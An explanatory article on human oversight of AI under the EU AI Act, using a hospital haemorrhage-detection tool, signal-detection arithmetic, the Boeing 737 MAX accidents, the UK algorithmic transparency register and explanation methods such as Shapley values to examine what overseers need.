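# Transparency, human oversight of AI, and the skills overseers need

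## What human oversight of AI is and what EU law requires

Human oversight of AI is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce the risks of its use. An overseer is a person an organisation assigns to do this. People supervised automatic machinery in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories before modern AI existed, and researchers have studied how they do it for decades. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first major law on AI, requires human oversight of every "high-risk" AI system, roughly one whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Ethical guidelines and government directives elsewhere contain similar demands.

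Such rules exist because testing and good engineering leave some errors in place, and a person who watches the system may catch them. The rules usually come with two conditions. The system must be transparent, meaning that overseers can get the information they need to judge it: its purpose, data, tested performance and limits, its logs, and the reasons for its outputs. Overseers must also have the training to use that information. People disagree about how far these two conditions make oversight work, partly because they mean different things by "oversight" and partly because they rarely specify what would count as success.

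*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the oversight roles with a hospital case. An AI tool analyses CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images of the brain), highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage, or bleed. A radiologist or emergency clinician checks the flags, reads the images and decides on treatment, often under time pressure. The tool can miss a bleed or raise a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary intervention. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's accuracy over time.

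For Gaube and colleagues, oversight requires an organisation to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in its structure. A doctor who happens to notice an odd output is not yet an overseer in this sense. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly looks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Under either definition, evidence that someone checked the outputs is not enough to show that a hospital's oversight is effective.

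### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

A hospital could put a radiologist in charge of the haemorrhage tool in different ways. One is to require her signature before any report leaves the department. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare it to a gate because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution.

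The tool could instead reorder the work queue by default, moving suspected bleeds to the top, while the radiologist watches and moves a scan back when she disagrees. This arrangement is commonly called "human on the loop", and Baum and Laux compare the radiologist's role to a switch. An influential older scale of automation treats the difference between approving and vetoing as one step among many. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that these two levels differ in kind. If the radiologist leaves the room, a level-six tool keeps reordering the queue, while a level-five tool waits for her approval.

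A third possibility is to review results in aggregate. Once a month the senior radiologist goes through the logs and compares the tool's flags with the final diagnoses. This comes too late for the patients in the log, but it can protect later ones, because the hospital can adjust the tool's threshold, ask the vendor to retrain it, or stop using it for some patients. Some faults, such as a slightly higher miss rate in one group of patients, only become visible this way, because each single miss looks like bad luck. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of what overseers must monitor across many decisions.

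A problem found under one arrangement can lead to action under another. In the hospital case, the radiologist corrects the tool's report for one patient and passes the problem on. The clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor, and a governance committee restricts it to certain patient groups. Gaube and colleagues also describe a separate layer of compliance officers, who can order retraining and who check that the hospital and vendor follow regulations and contracts.

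A radiologist may have to sign each diagnosis but only watch the queue, so whether there is "a human in the loop" depends on which process is meant. Legal writing often leaves this unspecified. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers frequently equate oversight with a person's presence in the decision chain, and they mention the usual reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". On their account, oversight under the AI Act requires a person who is positioned to correct the process and is prepared and able to do so. Signing every report puts the radiologist in the decision chain but may well not meet these conditions. Where the same radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it, Baum and Laux want designers to treat the double role as a problem to solve, because a person who forms her judgement through the tool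 is a weak independent check on it.

### What an overseer needs in order to be effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) further breaks down what it means to be prepared and able to correct a system. The paper, by computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

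The radiologist needs *epistemic access*, which means access to the relevant information. To achieve the aim, she must understand well enough what the tool is doing, which risks are present, what she can do about them and what will follow if she does it. She also needs *causal power*, which means the power to intervene. Someone who can only observe lacks it, as does someone whose stop button is broken or whose overrides the organisation ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective controls "pseudo-options".

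The third condition is *self-control*, the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability, and so can supervision so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. The last condition is *fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Conflicting duties can undermine these intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings, and who has a reason to neglect the second duty whenever fulfilling it would mean losing a candidate. A radiologist with a target for scans per hour faces a similar conflict.

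Philosophers usually treat the first three conditions as the requirements for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that if a hospital names a radiologist as overseer but gives her neither the information nor the power to act, she is not effective, and she is not morally responsible for the missed bleed. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that people can carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

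Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because the conditions above already cover its two parts, knowing what to do and being able to do it. They argue that training can help with all four conditions, since it can teach an overseer to recognise errors, notice when her attention slips, carry out an intervention and understand what the role demands. Making a system easier to understand helps with only one condition, epistemic access. Neither transparency nor training provides a stop button or more time per scan. If this analysis is right, the popular pair of conditions leaves out a good part of what oversight needs. The analysis is conceptual, though, and Sterz and colleagues call for considerable empirical research on which factors support which condition.

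*Automation bias*, the failure that worries lawmakers most, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition from psychology in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a radiologist might read a scan less closely because the AI hasn't flagged it.

When a tool has worked well for months, turning to other tasks is a rational use of time rather than laziness, and automation bias is especially likely with reliable, high-performing systems. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A machine's output can also act as an anchor, so a person who sees a high risk score first will then notice mainly the evidence that fits it. One possible remedy, mentioned by Sterz and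 colleagues, is to show the output only after the person has made up her own mind.

Some people also trust a system too little, or their own judgement too much, and override correct outputs. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting, a question that takes numbers to answer.

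### How to measure whether oversight helps

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's work as a signal detection task, in which she has to tell wrong outputs, the signal, from correct ones. Two rates describe her performance. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

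Suppose the haemorrhage tool produces 1,000 outputs, each either "bleed" or "no bleed", and 50 of them are wrong. The radiologist has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting an output means switching to the other one. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors and leaves 20, but she also turns 95 of the 950 correct outputs into errors. The hospital ends up with 115 errors, compared with 50 from the tool alone.

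This radiologist does not look careless. She catches most of the errors and leaves nine out of ten correct outputs alone. But correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces a lot of damage. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, oversight lowers the number of errors only when

$$F < H \cdot \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

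With $H$ at 60% and $e$ at 5%, the false-alarm rate must stay below about 3.2%. This threshold changes with the quality of the tool. In the table, the radiologist stays the same (60% hits, 10% false alarms) and only the tool's number of errors changes.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | She corrects | She spoils | Errors after oversight | Oversight helps if false alarms stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
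| 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 | 15% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 103 | 0.6% |

So the better the tool, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by overriding it. High reliability also encourages automation bias, which lowers the hit rate.

Could the radiologist do better just by overriding less often? Only slightly. Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called sensitivity, from her readiness to override, called the criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people use AI, gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

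$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a distance, in standard deviations, on a bell curve. Her $d'$ is about 1.5. On the theory's usual assumption of two equal bell curves, the best criterion for someone with that sensitivity is to override only in the clearest cases. She would then correct about 6 of the 50 errors and spoil about 3 correct outputs, and the total would fall from 50 to 47. Anything better than that requires her to discriminate better, and this is what advocates of transparency and of training each hope to achieve.

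The count treats all errors as equal, but in medicine a missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm may require only a second look. The same radiologist benefits patients on balance, even though she raises the number of errors, if her average correction does more than about 3.2 times (95 divided by 30) as much good as her average spoiled output does harm. The calculation also depends on the outputs being yes/no answers. If the output is a written report, she may replace a wrong one with another that is also wrong, or reject a correct one and still end up with a correct report.

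An organisation that records only the errors its overseers catch will misjudge how well they perform. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", and therefore places true but surprising statements beside the errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models how human skill and automated checking combine to detect errors, likewise holds the false-alarm rate fixed, because someone who rejects everything detects every error. In the example, a radiologist who rejected all 1,000 outputs would catch every error but wrongly reject 950 correct outputs.

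To measure both rates, the hospital needs cases with known answers, including enough that the AI got wrong. If a test contains very few errors, hit rates of 0% or 100% can occur by chance, and the formula for $d'$ then gives an infinite value. One standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so a radiologist who catches three out of three errors gets a hit rate of 87.5%.

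### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For the haemorrhage tool, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the hospital. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the product laws in the Act's Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body under those laws. It can also be intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as sifting job applications. The haemorrhage tool qualifies in the first way, because Annex I includes medical-device law, which normally requires an outside assessment of software that informs a diagnosis.

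Article 13, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, concerns information. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For the haemorrhage tool these would cover

- the intended purpose, the accuracy that the vendor measured and how it measured it, and known circumstances that could lower that accuracy, such as an unusual scanner setting;
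- foreseeable risks to health, safety or rights, including those from predictable misuse;
- where appropriate, performance on particular groups of patients and the kind of input data that the tool needs;
- where applicable, what the tool can do to help explain its output, and how to interpret that output;
- the human oversight measures, the maintenance that the tool needs, and how to collect and read its logs.

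The article leaves open which documents and tools should carry all this, and whether overseers can do anything useful with it.

Article 14, in the Commission's text, turns to the overseer. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures may be ones that the provider builds into the system, such as an override function in the image viewer, or ones that it identifies for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain scans. Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

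- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act names as automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

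The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 26, also in the Commission's text, sets out deployers' duties. Under Article 26(2), they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers can largely choose how to organise this work.

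Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version of these provisions with their four conditions and found that they matched fairly well. Abilities (a) and (c) correspond to epistemic access, (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, and the competence and authority in Article 26(2) to epistemic access and causal power. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, since the law regulates conduct and not motives, although the Act's fines give organisations a reason to take oversight seriously. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14(4) for mixing a very concrete item, the stop button, with a very vague one, understanding limitations. They regard the list as a loose collection of things that seemed useful during the legislative process. They also fault it for omitting the system's input, which matters because a radiologist who cannot tell that a scan is blurred will misjudge the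 tool's output. Article 13 partly fills that gap with its item on input data.

A larger gap is in how to prove that oversight works. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but sets no level. Article 13 requires the vendor to report the tool's accuracy, but none of these articles requires anyone to report the accuracy of the tool and the radiologist together, and the calculation above shows how much the two figures can differ. Technical standards, and eventually the courts, will have to settle what counts as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but possibly ineffective, and experiments with real overseers in each setting, which are expensive. A checklist could confirm that the hospital has an override button and a training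 certificate on file, but it could not have detected the 95 spoiled outputs.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

The Act divides the duties relevant to automation bias awkwardly between the vendor and the hospital. Ability (b) is part of the provider's duties, so the vendor must supply the tool in a way that lets the hospital's radiologists remain aware of the bias. But the hospital chooses the radiologists, sets their hours and decides how many scans each of them reads. Its duty under Article 26(2) covers competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias.

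Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division, with its focus on providers, does not adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause automation bias. They also question whether the Act should require only awareness of the bias when it could regulate the risk directly. A radiologist who knows about automation bias can still miss a bleed at the end of a night shift. They propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, which would at least let the legal duty follow the evidence as it develops.

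The Act's focus on awareness has some merit, because vendors can plausibly support awareness with warnings in the instructions or interface, but they cannot promise that overseers will stay vigilant. The "necessary support" in Article 26(2) could also cover workload and time per case, if authorities or courts read it that way. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Act singles out automation bias, because many other psychological factors, such as exhaustion and low motivation, also weaken oversight.

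### Human involvement does not remove high-risk status

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a company could not avoid these duties just by having an employee make the final decision. Data Protection Report's legal blog post *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that classification depends on a system's purpose and area of use, and a human reviewer changes neither. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot also be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

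However, Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. A program that polishes the wording of a manager's finished assessment may qualify. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that human involvement can count when a provider assesses whether an exemption applies. The exemption does not apply to the haemorrhage tool, which is high-risk under Annex I.

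The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) had not been finalised by October 2026. The extended consultation ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding either, and the section on general principles leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. Market surveillance authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, and a company that relies on its human reviewer to stay out of the high-risk category would be taking a considerable risk.

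### What changed in July 2026

The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but left Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged.

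AI literacy is general knowledge that lets a person use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It differs from oversight competence, which is the ability to detect and correct the errors of one particular system in one particular task. A radiologist might be able to explain well how image-recognition software learns and still not know that the tool they use tends to miss small bleeds near the skull. Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, while Article 26(2) covers oversight competence for high-risk systems only.

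The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Under the new text, they must instead take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still take into account people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the persons affected. The new text also moves some of the work to public bodies. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, the Commission and member states must support organisations' efforts, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

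In the preamble, the legislators cite reports from businesses and others as their reason. These reports said that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that it created an extra burden, especially for smaller firms. The preamble refers to data on this burden but gives no figure. The same obligation would not suit both a hospital and a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter, for example. The legislators add that literacy ought to be a strategic priority for organisations whatever the law requires. AI Campus, which offers AI courses, welcomes the outcome in *EU AI Act* (2026) as a pragmatic recalibration and stresses that the duty remains.

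One argument against the change is that it leaves authorities less to check. Under the old wording, an authority could ask whether staff had reached a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now an organisation can answer that it took some supportive measures, and a short online course might be enough. The difference is limited because the words "to their best extent" already made the old rule a duty of effort, but that rule did name a result to aim for. For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4 was also the only one of these four articles that dealt with what users know.

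For high-risk systems, the stricter rule in Article 26(2) still stands. The hospital must appoint people who already have the necessary competence and training; encouraging them to acquire it is not enough. The amendment therefore does not allow the hospital to put an unprepared radiologist in charge of the haemorrhage tool. However, while Article 4 has applied since February 2025, the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 have been delayed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I, but now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until 2 December 2027, the weakened Article 4 is the only one of the four in operation.

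The legislators justify the delay on the grounds that technical standards are late and national authorities have been slow to form. Without these, companies would face high costs and little certainty about how to comply. This argument is reasonable for provisions as vague as Article 14(4), because much of the detail will have to come from the standards.

The haemorrhage tool falls under the later date, and two further provisions could reduce the duties that apply to it. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws, including medical-device law, already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit Articles 13 and 14 for the systems concerned. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes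 significantly. A vendor that first sells a model in 2027 can therefore keep selling it after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

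## The view that overseers must be able to see how a system works

An overseer can correct a system only if she has some way to tell its wrong outputs from its right ones. Suppose the radiologist overseeing the haemorrhage tool sees only its verdict, "bleed" or "no bleed", with no scan, patient history or record of the tool's past performance. However often she overrides it, she can't pick out the errors, so her hit rate will equal her false-alarm rate and her sensitivity, $d'$, will be zero.

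When $H = F$, overriding reduces errors only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a radiologist who rejects every tenth output at random will on average correct 5 errors and spoil 95 correct outputs, raising the total from 50 errors to 140. Training and authority would not help her, because they improve the use of cues and she has none. On this argument, transparency is a precondition for oversight, and other measures help only once it is in place.

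Even a modest cue can help an overseer reduce errors when she would otherwise add them, without any improvement in her skill. The radiologist who corrected 60% of errors but spoiled 10% of correct outputs raised the number of errors in 1,000 outputs from 50 to 115. Suppose the vendor adds a low-confidence mark to 100 of those outputs, including 40 of the 50 errors. If she reviews only the marked outputs, at the same two rates, she corrects 24 errors and spoils 6 correct outputs. Sixteen of the original errors remain among the marked outputs and 10 among the rest, so the total, including the 6 she introduced, falls to 32.

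The argument shows that an overseer needs a cue, but that cue need not come from inside the system. A radiologist can normally read the scan herself. Seeing into the system matters most when the overseer has no independent way to check the answer, or too little time to do so. A recruiter, for example, never learns how the applicants she rejected would have performed, and a pilot may have a few minutes at most to check.

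### What the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know

The EDPS uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of failed oversight, and two accident investigators have described in detail what its pilots knew. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a fairly simple automatic function, not AI. Boeing added it because the new, larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS used only one sensor to measure this angle. If the sensor indicated too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

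In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and the list of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing considered that MCAS worked in the background without any input from the crew, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that an existing procedure already covered a malfunction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the proposal. In their discussions, Boeing and the FAA did not consider the kind of failure that later occurred.

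On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements, then lost control. All 189 people on board died.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They did not know about MCAS either, but after 12 activations and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds they cut the power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. A third pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. The missing information therefore slowed the diagnosis but did not make a correction impossible, and the crew of flight 610 ran out of time. KNKT concluded, probably rightly, that pilots should have known about MCAS because this would have improved their chances.

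The first crew's ignorance also affected the second flight. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. He left out the stabiliser's movements and the switches he had used to stop them. KNKT attributes these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the effects and the failures were connected. The engineer worked on the speed and altitude problem, considered it solved and released the aircraft.

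A lack of information was only part of the problem. The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced speed and altitude alerts. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without these alerts. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. None of the crews on the three flights the NTSB examined responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action when many alerts appear together.

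The third of these flights, Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, even though information about the remedy had reached the airlines. The FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and the switches to use. According to the NTSB, which relied on preliminary reports, the crew discussed these switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft still tended to pitch down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. Judging by the recorded data, the switches were back in their normal position shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again.

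Boeing later changed MCAS itself as well as the manuals and training. The function now needs agreement between both sensors, activates only once in response to a false reading, and has a limit that pilots can overcome with the control column. These changes leave less for anyone to notice. The EDPS's account, in which pilots "became distrustful of MCAS", fits the Lion Air crew badly, since nobody had told them that it existed. They also did not know what triggered it, that it would repeat, or how to switch it off. They could have learned these basic facts without access to the software code.

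### What to disclose, and to whom

The pilots needed a short warning that pointed to one pair of switches, while the investigators needed second-by-second raw recordings from both sensors. Neither group could have done its job with the other's information. The same applies to AI systems such as the haemorrhage tool, where transparency comes in several layers for different readers.

| Layer | What it contains | Who needs it, and why |
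|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Purpose, error rates by patient group, known limits | Radiologists and clinical leads, to decide when to rely on the tool |
| Technical documentation | Design, training data, tests | Regulators, auditors and firms that build on the tool, to check the vendor's claims |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, software version, overrides | Safety officers and investigators, to find patterns and causes |
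| Displayed uncertainty | A confidence score beside each output | The radiologist, to choose which scans deserve more time |
| Explanation of one output | The image region or features behind a flag | The radiologist and the patient, to question a result |
| Public register | Who uses which tool, for what | Citizens, journalists and researchers, to find out that it exists |

Detail in the instructions matters, as error rates by group show. Suppose the tool misses 50 of 1,000 bleeds, or 5%. If 100 of the bleeds are in patients who have had brain surgery, and the tool misses 14 of these, its miss rate is 14% in that group and 4% in everyone else. A radiologist who knows only the average has no reason to check some scans more closely than others. With the rates for each group, the hospital can order a second reading for every patient who has had brain surgery. Article 13 of the AI Act requires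 figures of this kind only "where appropriate".

Logs have to record what the overseer did as well as what the tool did. If the hospital stores the tool's outputs but not the radiologist's overrides, it cannot calculate her hit rate or false-alarm rate, even when it knows the true diagnoses.

A confidence score is the most direct cue, as the example with the 100 marked outputs shows, but it works only if confidence falls when the system is likely to be wrong. When a well-calibrated tool displays 70% confidence, it is right about 70 times out of 100. The EDPS recommends both confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, and it warns that automated systems often assess their own limits poorly. It mentions a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when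 an overseer most needs a warning.

Technical documentation is often incomplete because the vendor doesn't have the information either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical recruitment system. The system converts CVs and job descriptions into numerical form, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter. Several of these steps use a general-purpose language model from another company. The recruitment system's vendor must show that the whole system meets the AI Act's requirements, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence. If the developer doesn't share it, the recruiter has to oversee a ranking that even her supplier cannot fully explain.

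Firms seem to accept this largely on trust. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK who worked for companies that use AI in their core business. Thirteen named the explainability of models as a key challenge, and ten described having to put "blind faith" in third parties' compliance. The researchers found the participants through their own networks and included no machine-learning engineers, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common these worries are across industry. But the interviews suggest that a customer can have a complete compliance file without knowing whether its contents are true.

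### The UK's public register

Public registers serve people who have no contract with the vendor and may not know that a system exists. In November 2021, the UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template in which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The completed records appear on the government's website. According to a minister's answer of 13 February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the standard covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public".

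Few bodies took part while the standard was voluntary. The government announced in February 2024 that it would make the standard mandatory, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) later defined which organisations and tools this covers. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that there were 125 by April 2026.

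It is hard to know what share of the tools in use this represents. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. The commitment left out any tools identified after March. It also left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies and regulators that operate at some distance from ministers, although the mandatory standard applies to them too. The document's claim that this gives "a full picture" of central government services therefore goes too far. The records are useful to citizens who find them, but a missing record does not show that no algorithm was involved.

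### Explaining a single output

Most research on explainable AI addresses a different question, why a system produced a particular output. A common method uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture fairly among its members. Applied to AI, the method gives each input feature a share of the prediction.

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether an applicant will default on a loan. It gives a risk of 10% for someone with neither a low income nor a missed payment, 20% for someone with only a low income, 30% for someone with only a missed payment, and 50% for someone with both. For an applicant with both, each feature's share of the increase from 10% to 50% depends on which feature is added first, so the method calculates the shares in both orders and averages them.

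| Order | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 30 points (20% to 50%) |
| Missed payment first | 20 points (30% to 50%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
| Average | 15 points | 25 points |

The two credits add up to 40 points, exactly the difference between 10% and 50%. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

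where $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. Twenty features already have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values.

The result doesn't show that the two factors have an extra effect when they occur together. Low income alone adds 10 points and a missed payment alone adds 20, which would bring the risk to 40%. The last 10 points come from the combination, and the method splits them evenly between the two factors. The credits also depend on who the applicant is compared with, so two different explanations can both be mathematically correct. If the bank compares this applicant only with other people on low incomes, the starting point is 20%, income gets no credit, and the missed payment gets all 30 points.

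A bigger problem for an overseer is that the explanation is about the model, not the applicant. The loan officer learns that the missed payment contributed 25 points. She doesn't learn whether the applicant really missed a payment or a clerk booked it to the wrong account, because the numbers are the same either way. She also doesn't learn whether 50% is a good estimate. To find out either, she would have to check the payment record and how many similar applicants defaulted in the past. At best, she can use the Shapley values to decide which entry is most worth checking.

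*Counterfactual explanations* instead describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Suppose the bank refuses applicants whose risk is above 25%. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would have been 20% and the bank would have approved the loan. With a higher income but the same missed payment, the risk would have been 30%, still too high. The explanation is then "you would have received the loan if you had not missed a payment". An applicant can act on this, or dispute it if she paid on time, without understanding the model.

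This method also lets the bank choose which explanation to give. If the bank's limit were 35%, either change would have been enough, and the bank could mention income and omit the disputed payment. Like a Shapley value, a counterfactual takes the recorded facts and the model's predictions as given, so it can't show whether they are wrong. Experiments can test whether such explanations help people catch errors in practice. Newer language models also write out their reasoning, and it is a further question whether that reasoning reflects how they reached the answer.

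### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use *interpretable models* when the stakes are high, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. The credit model above is an example because it consists entirely of four percentages, which a loan officer can look at to ask whether the combination deserves another 10 points.

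Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong some of the time. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, the overseer receives a false account in the other 10% and cannot tell which cases those are.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known medical case in which a readable model revealed a dangerous rule. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one readable model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, but the hospitals had sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A tool that followed the rule might have sent them home. The most accurate model was a neural network,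 but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that they could not see.

This is perhaps the best evidence for the view. An accuracy test on data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because the test data contained the same pattern and the rule predicted those deaths correctly. To find the error, someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to see that it was absurd.

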